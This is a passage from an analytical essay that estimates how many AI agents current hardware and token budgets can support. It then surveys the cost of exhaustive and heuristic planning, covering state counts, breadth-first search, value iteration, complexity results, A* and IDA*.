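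Long contexts also slow decoding, because the rack has to read a request's entire KV cache for each new token. The cache is 280 megabytes for a short input and about 4.5 gigabytes for a long one. About 1,800 requests with short inputs can share a rack before their caches amount to as much data as the weights, compared with about 110 requests with long inputs, so batching saves much less when inputs are long.

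The figure of 14 million agents is probably too low, though, because Epoch AI assumes that every request is processed from scratch. A provider that has cached an agent's history can avoid reprocessing most of the input. SemiAnalysis says this reuse is extremely high in agent workloads.

Epoch AI's own figures allow a rough correction. To give every agent 35 tokens per second, a rack must finish each decoding step within 29 milliseconds. At 30% of peak memory speed, loading the weights takes 2.9 milliseconds, and the fixed delay takes another 5. That leaves about 21 milliseconds for reading the agents' caches. Each agent's cache takes 0.026 milliseconds to read, so there is enough time for 800 agents per rack. All the racks together could then run about 38 million agents with 128,000 tokens of context, and more with speculative decoding.

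Operators also have to store the caches while agents wait for their tools. SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations fill the chips' fast memory, so operators have to move caches to ordinary memory or disks and back, and send each conversation to the machine that holds its cache.

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index, a measure designed for this kind of work. It estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones to process. The index accounts for memory size and the speed of connections between chips as well as arithmetic. According to the Russian technology site ixbt.com, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), one GB300 scores eight times as high as an H200, an Nvidia chip of the previous generation. The index is theoretical, and when Epoch AI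 checked it against a newer Kimi model, K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted output.

### Many agents or a few

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If between a quarter and a half of that served customers, they had 2.5% to 7.5% of the world's total. If all other chips also produced as many tokens per unit of compute as the GB200 and GB300, OpenAI's customers could have run roughly 11 to 32 million agents with 25,000-token requests, or 1 to 3 million with 128,000-token requests and no reuse of caches. Since the leading models have hundreds of millions of users, only a small minority could have had an agent running all day.

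A provider with fixed capacity can serve more agents by giving each of them fewer tokens. If every step has ten options, dividing the same tokens among ten times as many agents means each agent plans one fewer step ahead. This is usually worthwhile if the agents have separate and fairly simple tasks.

If a plan's benefit appears only at the fifth step, ten agents that all search the same four steps will miss it, and one agent that searches five steps ahead would be the better choice. But the ten can find the plan if each takes a different one of the ten possible first actions and searches the four steps after it, so that together they cover all five. Ten agents therefore lose depth compared with one only if they work on different problems or duplicate each other's search.

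The same chips can also run more agents if the agents use a smaller model. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents the chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run, based on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production. The estimate is tens to hundreds of millions of agents with today's most capable models, and about 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. Running day and night, the more capable agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees.

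The estimate depends on data centres being ready for the chips, and Li and Bye warn that construction could delay them. The two totals also count different things. A weaker model may suggest worse actions or misjudge their consequences, in which case it needs more tokens to reach the same plan, if it can reach it at all.

Operators can now measure this capacity directly. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, has a benchmark called AA-AgentPerf that replays recorded coding sessions and adds agents until the system can no longer respond fast enough. The result is the number of agents per megawatt of power, which depends on the required speed. In the batch-size table, for example, a rack that gives each request 77 tokens per second serves ten times as many requests as one that gives each request 770.

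### What the money buys

The Apple engineers' reported $300 a day would buy about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI assumes 25 input tokens for every output token, with 80% of the input cached, which makes it cheaper. Each million output tokens then costs $60 with Opus and $12 with Kimi, including input. Moonshot charges $4 per million for Kimi's output alone, so the other $8 pays for input. An agent with a longer history would spend an even larger share of its budget on input.

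These prices are also a check on the hardware estimate. SemiAnalysis puts the full cost of owning and running a GB200 at $2.21 an hour and a GB300 at $2.65. If the racks produced tokens at Epoch AI's rate for 25,000-token requests, the hardware would cost about 40 cents per million output tokens, a thirtieth of Kimi's price. With 128,000-token requests, it would cost about $4.60 per million.

Epoch AI guesses that Moonshot charges close to what it costs to run the model. If so, Moonshot's chips produce far fewer tokens per dollar than the estimate implies, perhaps because they are older or often idle. If not, Moonshot has a very large margin. We should therefore treat the capacity figures as closer to a ceiling than to what customers can buy today.

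Prices are falling quickly. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has dropped by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, depending on the level chosen. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that this is faster than for any earlier transformative technology. But what matters to someone using an agent is the cost of a finished task:

cost per completed task = (tokens per attempt × price per token) / success rate

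If the price per token falls to a tenth but the agent uses twenty times as many tokens, each attempt costs twice as much. If the success rate also rises from 20% to 80%, a completed task costs half as much. If the success rate stays at 20%, a completed task costs twice as much. The formula assumes that the user can recognise a failed attempt at no cost and that another attempt has the same chance of success.

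A dollar budget buys ten times as many tokens when the price falls tenfold, but only if the user stays with a model of the same quality. Many users move to the newest model instead. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, valued at the prices customers pay. At the 90th percentile, the figure was over $7,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, reads OpenAI's chart as showing about $50 a day in April and $150 in June.

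OpenAI doesn't pay customer prices for its own models, so its researchers probably use more than they would if they had to. The same probably applies to Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer outside the research teams who created the open-source agent OpenClaw. He ran 100 coding agents for a month, and OpenAI covered the $1.3 million bill. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* puts this at about $13,000 per agent, or roughly $430 a day. Without the faster service he chose, it would have been about $3,000 per agent, so speed accounted for more than three-quarters of the bill.

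Most of the tokens Steinberger paid for were probably input. daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens* reports a total of 603 billion tokens over 7.6 million requests. Requests averaged 79,000 tokens, and each agent sent one about every 34 seconds on average, day and night. At 35 tokens per second, an agent could write at most about 1,200 tokens in that time.

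### How fast one agent can write

A stream of 35 tokens per second produces about 3 million tokens in 24 hours and 1 million in an eight-hour working day. An agent with a single stream therefore can't spend $300 a day on Opus at that speed. To use all 5 million tokens, it needs two streams running around the clock or five during working hours. Opus runs somewhat faster, at 40 to 45 tokens per second in Epoch AI's spot checks, but one stream still produces less than 4 million tokens a day. Waiting for tools reduces this further.

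With shorter deadlines, time sets by far the lowest limit on tokens. In one minute, a stream at 35 tokens per second produces 2,100 tokens, enough for 21 node expansions at 100 tokens each. With ten options per step, the agent can search a little over one step ahead. An hour is enough for about three steps, and a day for about four and a half.

Faster chips speed up a single stream less than one might expect. The model can't start on a token before it has finished the previous one, so every delay adds up. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* calculates that, in one setup, the memory of Nvidia's B200 chip could deliver data fast enough for 3,047 tokens per second to one user, but says real systems fall far short of this. Chips lose the time starting and coordinating many small operations. Each new generation moves two to three times as much data per second, but the wait before the data starts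 to arrive has not shortened. Without speculative decoding, the delay of 5 milliseconds per token in Epoch AI's calculation would by itself limit a stream to 200 tokens per second, or 17 million a day.

Running several streams helps if the agent can divide its deliberation among them. Searching four steps ahead with ten options at each step takes about 10,000 expansions, or 1 million tokens. This takes eight hours with a single stream but about five minutes with a hundred, because they can explore separate branches. A long argument can't be divided this way if each step builds on the one before, so extra streams can only produce alternative versions of it.

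OpenAI's researchers already rely on parallel agents. In August they used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. Half of the researchers spent at least $600 a day and a tenth spent at least $7,000, so the average was at least $940 per researcher, or about $300 per agent-workday. At $60 per million tokens, $300 would buy 5 million tokens, five times what one stream at 35 tokens per second can write in eight hours. The agents probably ran faster, used more expensive models or read longer histories than in Epoch AI's example.

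### Supply and demand

Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size is growing 3.4 times a year. Memory speed is growing faster, at 4.1 times a year, but the slower growth in arithmetic capacity is the limit in the long run. Demand seems to be growing about tenfold a year, based on the number of tokens that Google processes and an estimate for all providers by the newsletter Exponential View.

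Both include input tokens as well as output tokens and combine small models with large ones, so they are weak evidence about demand for a model like Kimi K2.6. Better models also attract new uses while more efficient small models take over existing ones, and Epoch AI can't separate these effects.

Epoch AI estimated current demand from programmers. There are about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily, which would be about 14 million people. If they all used it as heavily as employees at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. With 25,000-token requests, the chips could produce 6 billion tokens per second. At the growth rates above, demand would overtake that supply in about five months under the high estimate, or about three years under the low one. With 128,000-token requests, the high estimate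 is already eight times the supply.

Capacity for agents has recently grown faster than 3.4 times a year. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, applied the Inference Performance Index to all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 and estimated that they had 4.6 times the agent capacity of those sold up to a year earlier, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. Peak arithmetic speed grew only 2.6 times over the same period. The 90% range covers only uncertainty about how many chips of each kind companies sold and installed. It doesn't cover errors in the index, which matter if real performance falls further below the prediction on some chips than on others.

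Li's figure probably won't hold for another year, because much of the growth came from replacing Nvidia's previous generation with Blackwell, the family that includes the GB200 and GB300. Blackwell chips now provide about 73% of agent capacity but only half of peak arithmetic. Epoch AI expects the next step, from the GB300 to Nvidia's VR200, to multiply capacity per chip by about 2.2, compared with eight for the step from the H200 to the GB300. The number and power of new chips are rising more steadily. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

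The steepest growth figure is for OpenAI's researchers, whose spending on coding agents has recently been doubling about every month, according to an October entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A year at that rate would multiply their spending by about 4,000, so the rate can't last long. The estimate comes from fitting a curve whose growth rate can change abruptly, and it uses only a few months of data from one company with unusual access to compute. It also measures dollars, so a switch to a more expensive model would raise it even if token use stayed the same. Willison guesses that the jump in late July came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

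If demand grows faster than supply, either prices rise or providers ration tokens. Epoch AI saw signs of both in May 2026. Chip rental prices had risen about 30% that year, and Anthropic had lowered its usage limits at peak hours. If tokens per agent fell by two-thirds, an agent with ten options per step would lose about half a step of planning depth.

Li and Bye think the opposite could also happen. If only 20% of the projected hardware served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it kept growing fivefold annually. Unless customers buy much more than the revenue trend suggests, there will be more capacity than they want at today's prices. Prices should then fall, and an agent with a fixed dollar budget would get more tokens.

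## Measuring the state space and the cost of exhaustive planning

The estimate b^d grows with the length of the plan, but the number of states stays the same. An agent that remembers the states it has seen and can expand up to N nodes can therefore plan exhaustively, to any depth, if the problem has no more than N states.

### Counting states

One can describe a state as a list of facts, each true or false. Every extra fact doubles the number of combinations, so n facts allow up to 2^n states. Ten facts allow 1,024 states, and 50 allow about 10^15. A software project with 50 tests that can each pass or fail has that many possible combinations of test results.

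With n facts, the number of states is usually below 2^n because facts constrain one another. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) describes blocks with facts such as "A is on B" and "C is clear", meaning that nothing is on top of C. Three blocks need 12 such facts, which allow 4,096 combinations, but the blocks can be arranged in only 13 ways. With ten blocks, there are 110 facts and about 10^33 combinations, but only 59 million possible arrangements.

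A better count includes only the states that the rules allow. In the sliding puzzle with 15 tiles on a 4×4 board, the tiles and the gap have 16! possible orders, and sliding can reach exactly half of them. A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, which gives 3^361 or about 10^172 patterns, of which roughly 1% are legal. Chess positions are harder to count, so the table uses a common estimate.

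| Game or puzzle | States | Possible sequences of moves |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 5,478 | 255,168 |
| 15-tile puzzle | about 10^13 | no limit |
| Chess | about 10^44 | about 10^123 |
| Go | about 10^170 | about 10^506 |

The sequence counts for chess and Go are b^d estimates, assuming 35 options on each of 80 turns in chess and 250 options on each of 211 turns in Go. If a typical game of Go lasts 150 turns, the number of sequences drops to 10^360, while the number of states stays the same. The tile puzzle has no limit on the number of sequences, because a player can slide one tile back and forth forever.

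Action sequences outnumber states because many sequences lead to the same state. Suppose an agent has ten unrelated edits to make to a program. Each edit is either done or not done, so there are 1,024 states, but the agent could make all ten edits in 3.6 million different orders. A planner that compares orders does thousands of times more work than one that compares states.

### Breadth-first search

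Breadth-first search examines states in order of their distance from the start. The planner keeps a queue of states to expand and a list of every state it has seen, and puts the starting state in both. It then repeatedly takes the oldest state from the queue, generates its successors, and discards any that are already on the list. It adds the others to both the queue and the list, recording the state and action that led to each. When the planner reaches the goal, it follows these records back to the start to get the plan. If the queue is empty before then, there is no plan.

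In Helmert's three-block problem, the starting state has three successors, all of them new. Expanding those three gives ten states, five of which the planner has already generated. Expanding the other five produces the last four states, including the goal. The whole search takes at most nine expansions, compared with up to 14 for a planner that keeps no list of the states it has generated. The plan is also the shortest possible, because the planner checks every state two moves away before any state three moves away.

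The planner expands each state at most once, so the time is proportional to the number of states multiplied by the branching factor. Memory is proportional to the number of states, since the list has to hold them all. Both double with each added fact. The table shows the worst case, in which all 2^n combinations of n facts are possible and the planner reaches the goal last. The figures for an ordinary program are based on expanding a million states per second and storing each one in eight bytes. The last column is for a language model that writes out every expansion in 100 tokens.

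| Facts | States | Time | Memory | Tokens for a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 millisecond | 8 kilobytes | 100,000 |
| 20 | 1 million | 1 second | 8 megabytes | 100 million |
| 30 | 1 billion | 18 minutes | 9 gigabytes | 110 billion |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 13 days | 9 terabytes | 110 trillion |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 36 years | 9 petabytes | 1.1 × 10^17 |

A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more facts in the same time. For a language model, a day's budget of 5 million tokens would be enough for 15 facts.

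### Value iteration

Breadth-first search assumes that the agent knows what each action will do. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent doesn't know which state it will be in after the first step, so it needs a policy that gives an action for each state rather than a fixed sequence of actions. A Markov decision process describes this kind of problem with a set of states, a set of actions, a cost for each action in each state, and the probabilities of the possible next states. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

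Value iteration computes V(s), the lowest expected total cost from state s onwards. A cost that comes one step later counts only α times as much, where α is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The values have to satisfy Bellman's equation:

V(s) = min over actions a of [ cost(s, a) + α · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The planner starts with V = 0 everywhere, calculates the right-hand side for every state, uses the results as the new values, and repeats. Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989) explain in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming* that each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most α, so the values converge. The best action in each state is then the one that gives the minimum.

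Suppose an agent has a broken program. A quick patch costs 1 and works one time in five, while a rewrite costs 3 and always works. With α = 0.9, the first sweep gives the broken state a value of 1, because the patch is cheaper and later costs don't count yet. The second gives 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 1.72, and the next three give 2.24, 2.61 and 2.88. On the sixth sweep the patch would come to 3.07, so the rewrite is better, and the value becomes 3 and stays there. Each sweep adds one step of lookahead, so an agent planning only five steps ahead would still choose the patch.

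A sweep covers every outcome of every action in every state. With 1,000 states, ten actions per state and two outcomes per action, that is 20,000 outcomes. Reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 takes 66 sweeps at α = 0.9, or 1.3 million outcomes. Searching 66 steps ahead without reusing results for repeated states would mean following 20^66 paths, or about 10^86. At α = 0.99, the planner needs 688 sweeps, which is still feasible. But adding ten yes-or-no facts to the state would multiply both the number of states and the work in each sweep by 1,024.

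### Complexity results

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory they require grows with the length of the input. The classification of a planning problem depends heavily on whether the input lists every state or only the facts that make up a state, because a list of facts is exponentially shorter.

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) studies planning problems whose input lists every state. If the agent can always see which state it is in, a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. This holds for tasks with a fixed number of steps and for endless tasks where the agent minimizes either discounted total cost or average cost per step. The problem is also P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest that can be solved in polynomial time,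 so a large number of processors working in parallel most likely can't solve it very quickly. They can if each action has only one possible outcome.

If the agent sees only part of the state, the problem with a fixed number of steps becomes PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The best action can depend on everything the agent has observed so far. With two possible observations per step, there are about a billion possible observation histories after 30 steps. An agent working in an unfamiliar codebase sees only part of the state, since it knows only the files it has opened.

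Bylander's inputs list facts instead of states. He used the planning language STRIPS, in which each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true or false before the agent can take it, and postconditions, the facts that it makes true or false. Although the agent knows the starting state completely and its actions always work, deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. This holds even if every action has only two preconditions, both requiring a fact to be true, and two postconditions.

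One half of his proof is a method that needs very little memory. A plan for n facts never needs 2^n steps or more, because a plan that long would visit some state twice and the agent could cut out the loop. To check whether a plan of a given length exists, the planner tries every possible state as the halfway point and checks each half the same way, then each quarter, and so on. With 50 facts there are 50 levels of halving, and the planner stores only a few states at each level, which takes about a kilobyte, while breadth-first search could need 9 petabytes. But the planner repeats the same checks, and in the worst case it would make more than 10^767 of them.

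The other half shows that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Bylander represents the contents of each memory cell in an arbitrary computer with limited memory as facts, and each step of its computation as actions, so that a plan exists exactly when the computer would answer yes. Any planner, including a language model, that solved all such planning problems quickly would therefore provide a quick way to solve every other problem in PSPACE.

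Littman (1997), in *Probabilistic Propositional Planning*, studied problems in which states are described by true-or-false facts and actions have uncertain outcomes. Deciding whether some plan reaches the goal with a required probability is EXPTIME-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. If plans are limited to a polynomial number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete. Littman also showed that several compact ways of describing such problems are interchangeable, so the difficulty doesn't depend on which of them is used.

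The results for Markov decision processes listed by state are consistent with those for processes described by facts. Since n facts give up to 2^n states, time that is polynomial in the number of states can be exponential in the number of facts. Mathematicians have proved that EXPTIME-complete problems have no polynomial-time solution, but for PSPACE-complete problems this is widely believed and not proved.

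### The curse of dimensionality

Many quantities, such as a robot's position or a company's cash balance, vary continuously. A planner can divide each one into intervals and treat every combination of intervals as a state. With ten intervals per quantity, three quantities give 1,000 states and ten give 10 billion. The mathematician Richard Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality in 1957.

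Chow and Tsitsiklis proved that a cleverer method can't avoid it in general. They considered problems with n continuous state variables and m continuous action variables, where the costs and probabilities change smoothly. The planner can ask for the cost of an action in a state, or for how likely it is to lead to a particular next state. To compute V to within an error of ε at every state, it needs a number of queries that grows at least as fast as

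( 1 / ((1 − α)² ε) )^(2n+m)

The exponent is 2n + m because each query about a probability specifies a current state, a next state and an action. If a planner skips too many combinations, one can change the problem at those combinations so that the correct values move by more than 2ε while the planner's answer stays the same. Halving the permitted error multiplies the number of queries by 2^7 = 128 with three state variables and one action variable, and by 2^14, or about 16,000, with six state variables and two action variables.

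An agent needs good actions more than accurate values. *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming* claimed that the same limits apply to finding a nearly optimal policy. Chow and Tsitsiklis (2007) withdrew their short argument for this claim in *Errata “The Complexity of Dynamic Programming”*, but they still think the claim is probably true.

Rust (1996) found that a planner that samples states at random can avoid exponential growth for some problems in which the agent chooses among a finite number of actions. Bray (2022), in *A Comment on “Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality”*, showed that this requires all but a vanishingly small fraction of the state variables to behave almost like independent random numbers spread evenly over their range. Most planning problems don't meet this condition, because tomorrow's state depends heavily on today's.

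### Why many problems are easier

These theorems describe how the computation needed for the hardest cases in a family of problems grows with problem size. They don't show how much a typical case needs. Bylander cites evidence that NP-complete problems, whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time but may not be able to find that quickly, are hard only within narrow ranges. He also cites his own result that a planner can solve most STRIPS problems efficiently under certain assumptions about how they arise.

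Small differences in the rules can affect the difficulty of planning more than the number of states does. Suppose an agent has to install one of 100 software packages, and a package may require others to be installed first. There are up to 2^100 states, but the agent can install whatever is ready until it reaches the target, which takes at most 100 steps. Bylander's results cover this case and its variations. If some packages can't be installed when others are present, finding any plan becomes NP-complete in general, because an early installation can permanently block a later one. If installing a package can also remove others, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

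Even in the easy version, finding the plan with the fewest installations is NP-complete. The same package may help with several requirements, which makes it hard to choose the smallest set that covers them all.

Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, found the same contrast in rearranging stacks of blocks. Putting every block on the table and rebuilding takes at most two moves per block. A slightly better method moves a block straight to its final place when it can and otherwise puts one on the table. This method runs in polynomial time, and its plans are at most twice as long as the shortest. Finding the shortest plan, however, is NP-hard.

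Gupta and Nau showed that the problem is hard because of what they call deadlocks, where blocks are in each other's way. Planning researchers had used blocks mainly to study cases where achieving one goal undoes another, but those cases aren't the source of the difficulty. In Gupta and Nau's example, A sits on B, which sits on C, while D sits on E. The goal is to have A on E, E on B, and D on C. A can't move onto E until D has moved off it, and D can't move onto C until A has moved off the stack above C. A also blocks itself, because it has to end up above B but E must go in between.

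Moving A to the table first breaks both deadlocks, and the agent can finish in five moves. If it moves D to the table first, it still has to move A there too, and the plan takes six. The better choice is easy to see with five blocks. Choosing the fewest blocks to set aside becomes harder when many deadlocks overlap. It is then as hard as removing the fewest arrows from a network so that no cycles remain, which is an NP-complete problem. An agent that accepts a few wasted moves can skip this search.

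However, Gupta and Nau show that even the shortest plan can be exponentially long if the table has limited room and the blocks differ in size.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with both of these restrictions. It has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, which start stacked on one peg in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a disk on a smaller one.

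In the Tower of Hanoi with n disks, each disk can be on any of the three pegs, and the order on each peg follows from the sizes, so there are 3^n states. The player has to move the other n − 1 disks out of the way before moving the largest, then move them back on top of it. The length of the shortest plan is therefore L(n) = 2L(n − 1) + 1, which gives 2^n − 1 moves. Almost every state allows three moves, so the usual estimate of the search tree's size, b^d for branching factor b and depth d, gives 3 to the power of 2^n − 1.

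| Disks | States | Moves in the shortest plan | b^d estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 7 | 2,187 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,023 | about 10^488 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 1,048,575 | about 10^500,000 |

Breadth-first search on the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi expands at most 59,049 states, which takes a fraction of a second at a million states per second, even though b^d is large enough to make planning look hopeless. Twenty disks would take about an hour at the same rate.

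A player who knows the rule for solving the Tower of Hanoi doesn't need to search. On odd-numbered moves, the player moves the smallest disk one peg along, cycling through the pegs in the same direction each time. That direction depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even and on which peg the stack should end up on. On even-numbered moves, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. Choosing the next move takes as little effort with 20 disks as with three.

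If a language model uses ten tokens to write each move, carrying out the plan for a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi takes about 10 million tokens, or three and a half days at 35 tokens per second, and none of that is deliberation. A test that asks a model to write out every move therefore measures its ability to produce long outputs as well as its ability to plan. If the agent can run code, it can instead write the rule for solving the puzzle as a short program, which takes no more tokens for 20 disks than for three.

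## Estimating search cost when a heuristic or sampling guides the planner

Breadth-first search spreads in every direction, including away from the goal. A planner that can tell which states look promising can skip most states, which can reduce the work by a factor of millions. In most cases, the remaining work still grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

### A* and iterative deepening

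A heuristic, h, estimates how far a state is from the goal. For sliding puzzles, the usual one is the Manhattan distance, which adds up how many squares each tile is from its goal position. A move shifts one tile by one square, so the true number of moves is never lower than this sum. A heuristic that never overestimates is called admissible.

A*, an algorithm from 1968, adds h to g, the cost of reaching the state from the start:

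f = g + h

This makes f an estimate of the lowest cost of any plan that passes through the state. The planner keeps a list of states it has generated but not yet expanded. It repeatedly takes the state with the lowest f, generates its successors, and adds them to the list unless it has already reached them at the same cost or less. It stops when the state it takes from the list is a goal. If h is admissible, the resulting plan has the lowest possible cost, because every state still on the list has an f at least as high as that plan's cost, and no plan through such a state can cost less than its f.

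A* has to store every state it generates. Iterative deepening, which chess programs used in the 1970s, needs very little memory. Korf (1985) introduced IDA*, a version that uses a heuristic. The planner sets a limit on f and follows one path at a time, turning back whenever f exceeds the limit. If it doesn't find the goal, it raises the limit to the lowest f that exceeded it and starts again. Repeating the search adds little work because most of a tree's nodes are on its last level. With ten options per step, all the earlier rounds together add about 11% to the last one. The overhead is larger when there are fewer options. With two per step, the version without a heuristic takes three times as much work as a single search, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Cost of Iterative Deepening*.

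The larger drawback of saving memory is that IDA* doesn't detect states it has already reached by another route. On the 15-tile puzzle, a search to depth 50 takes IDA* about 82 million expansions and A* about 5 million. Edelkamp (2002), in *Heuristic Search*, gives a more extreme example from a search for a deadlock in a communication protocol. IDA* with a table of visited states needed 206,000 expansions to reach depth 61. The table was then full, and the next round passed 97 million expansions without finishing. When Edelkamp stored one or two bits per state instead of the whole state, the same round took 230,000 expansions, and the search went on to find the deadlock at depth 70. With this method, the planner may mistake a new state for an old one and skip it.

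### How much a heuristic saves

In a paper that Edelkamp includes in the same volume, Korf, Reid and Edelkamp (2001) calculate how many nodes IDA* expands. A state i moves from the start is worth expanding in a search to depth d only if its h is at most d − i. If P(x) is the share of states with a heuristic value of x or less, the number of expansions is

b^0 · P(d) + b^1 · P(d − 1) + … + b^d · P(0)

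Suppose an agent has ten options at each step and a heuristic with values from 0 to 3. The value is 0 for 0.1% of states, at most 1 for 1%, and at most 2 for 10%. In a search to depth 6, the planner expands all 1,111 nodes down to level 3. It then expands 10% of the 10,000 nodes on level 4, 1% of the 100,000 on level 5 and 0.1% of the million on level 6, or 1,000 on each level. The total is 4,111 nodes, compared with 1.1 million without the heuristic. But a search to depth 7 expands 41,111 nodes, ten times as many as the search to depth 6.

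The same happens with any heuristic that meets the paper's conditions, because increasing d by one multiplies almost every term by b. The heuristic therefore reduces the effective depth of the search by a constant, m, so b^d becomes b^(d − m). It leaves the branching factor unchanged, although researchers had expected the heuristic to reduce it.

Korf, Reid and Edelkamp tested the formula on sliding-tile puzzles and Rubik's Cube. As heuristics, they used Manhattan distance for the tile puzzles and lookup tables of exact distances in simplified versions of the cube for Rubik's Cube. The last column of the table is b^m.

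| Puzzle | Branching factor | Search depth | Nodes with the heuristic | Moves saved | Work divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tiles | 1.73 | 31 | 160,000 | 9.2 | 160 |
| 15 tiles | 2.13 | 50 | 82 million | 25.9 | 300 million |
| 24 tiles | 2.37 | 100 | 1.2 × 10^19 | about 49 | 2 × 10^18 |
| Rubik's Cube | 13.35 | 17 | 114 billion | 7.2 | 120 million |

The predictions were exact for the 8-tile puzzle and within about 1% for the cube and most depths of the 15-tile puzzle. The 24-tile figure is only a prediction, since the search would have taken about 50,000 years on the workstation used.

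If an agent has T tokens and uses k of them per expansion, it can search to a depth of log(T/k) / log(b) + m, where m is the number of moves the heuristic adds. A better heuristic raises m by a few moves, but each further move still multiplies the tokens needed by b. Even a large m may not be enough for a language model. IDA* generates an average of 401 million nodes to solve the 15-tile puzzle, which takes about 190 million expansions. An ordinary program that expands a million states per second would need about three minutes. At 100 tokens per expansion, a language model would need 19 billion tokens, or about ten years at 5 million tokens a day.

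The formula requires a consistent heuristic, meaning that the estimates for two states never differ by more than the distance between them. Zahavi, Felner and colleagues (2014) show in *Predicting the Performance of IDA\*, using Conditional Distributions* that the formula becomes inaccurate without this property, and that it can also be far off for a single starting state. A neural network trained to estimate distances usually has no guarantee of consistency. This doesn't make its estimates less useful, but it does make the number of expansions harder to predict. On Rubik's Cube, Zahavi and colleagues had 24 equally good estimates for each state. Picking one at random at every state made the heuristic inconsistent, yet it led to fewer expansions than always using the same one.

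A heuristic can also do better than a constant saving if its estimates keep pace with the distance. The tables for Rubik's Cube never give a value above 11, so they can't rule anything out until the search is within 11 moves of its limit. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, and his co-authors prove that A* on a tree does have a lower effective branching factor if the estimates stay within a small enough percentage of the true cost and there aren't too many near-optimal solutions. (The effective branching factor is that of a uniform tree with as many nodes as the search visited.)

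Suppose there is one goal, 20 steps away, and the estimates are always 20% too low. An agent that goes j steps down a wrong branch has to come back, so its true distance is 20 + j and its f is j + 0.8 × (20 + j), or 16 + 1.8j. After three steps, f is 21.4, which exceeds the correct plan's 20 steps, so A* follows wrong branches for only two steps. If the goal is 40 steps away, it follows them for four. The search still grows exponentially with distance, but the exponent is about a ninth of the distance. With ten options per step, the effective branching factor falls to about 1.3.

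### When a nearly perfect heuristic doesn't help

*How Good is Almost Perfect?* (Helmert and Röger, 2008) shows that A* can need exponentially many expansions on common planning tasks, even when its heuristic is wrong by only a small constant. Work from the 1970s proved that A* with such a heuristic goes almost straight to the goal if the problem has a single goal state and only one path to each state, but common planning tasks don't meet these conditions.

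One example is a robot with two arms that has to carry balls from one room to another. With 16 balls, the shortest plan takes 47 actions and there are about 10.1 million states. If the heuristic always underestimates the remaining distance by one action, A* has to expand at least 5 million of those states. If it underestimates by three, A* has to expand nearly all of them and does no better than breadth-first search.

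The robot can take the balls in any order and in any pairs, so half of all states lie on some shortest plan. With a heuristic that is one too low, each of these states appears to be on a plan of 46 actions, and A* must check them all before ruling out such a plan. Most of the remaining states are on plans only two actions longer. With the ten unrelated edits to a program, all 1,024 combinations likewise lie on a shortest plan, and an error of one would make A* check every combination except the finished program.

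Helmert and Röger find similar growth when a lift collects passengers from different floors and when an agent moves the top block of a tower to the bottom. In the block task, with a heuristic error of one, A* has to expand at least 17,045 states for ten blocks and 103 million for 15.

These results apply to agents that use a language model or another trained network to judge states, because that judgement is a learned heuristic. Better training may make the estimates more accurate, but even small remaining errors can leave the search for the shortest plan exponential. Beyond some point, the agent gains more from changing how it searches than from better estimates. In the ball-carrying task, for example, a planner that treats the balls as interchangeable needs only polynomial time.

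The agent could also accept a plan that isn't the shortest. Helmert and Röger note that two leading optimal planners could solve no more than 8 of the 20 standard ball-carrying tasks, while planners that accept any plan solved all 20 in a few milliseconds. As a compromise, a planner can multiply h by a weight such as 1.5 in the formula for f. It then usually expands far fewer states, and if h is admissible, its plan is at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. A learned heuristic sometimes overestimates, so this guarantee no longer holds, but an agent repairing software seldom needs proof that no shorter repair exists. The agent can also reduce d by planning towards subgoals.

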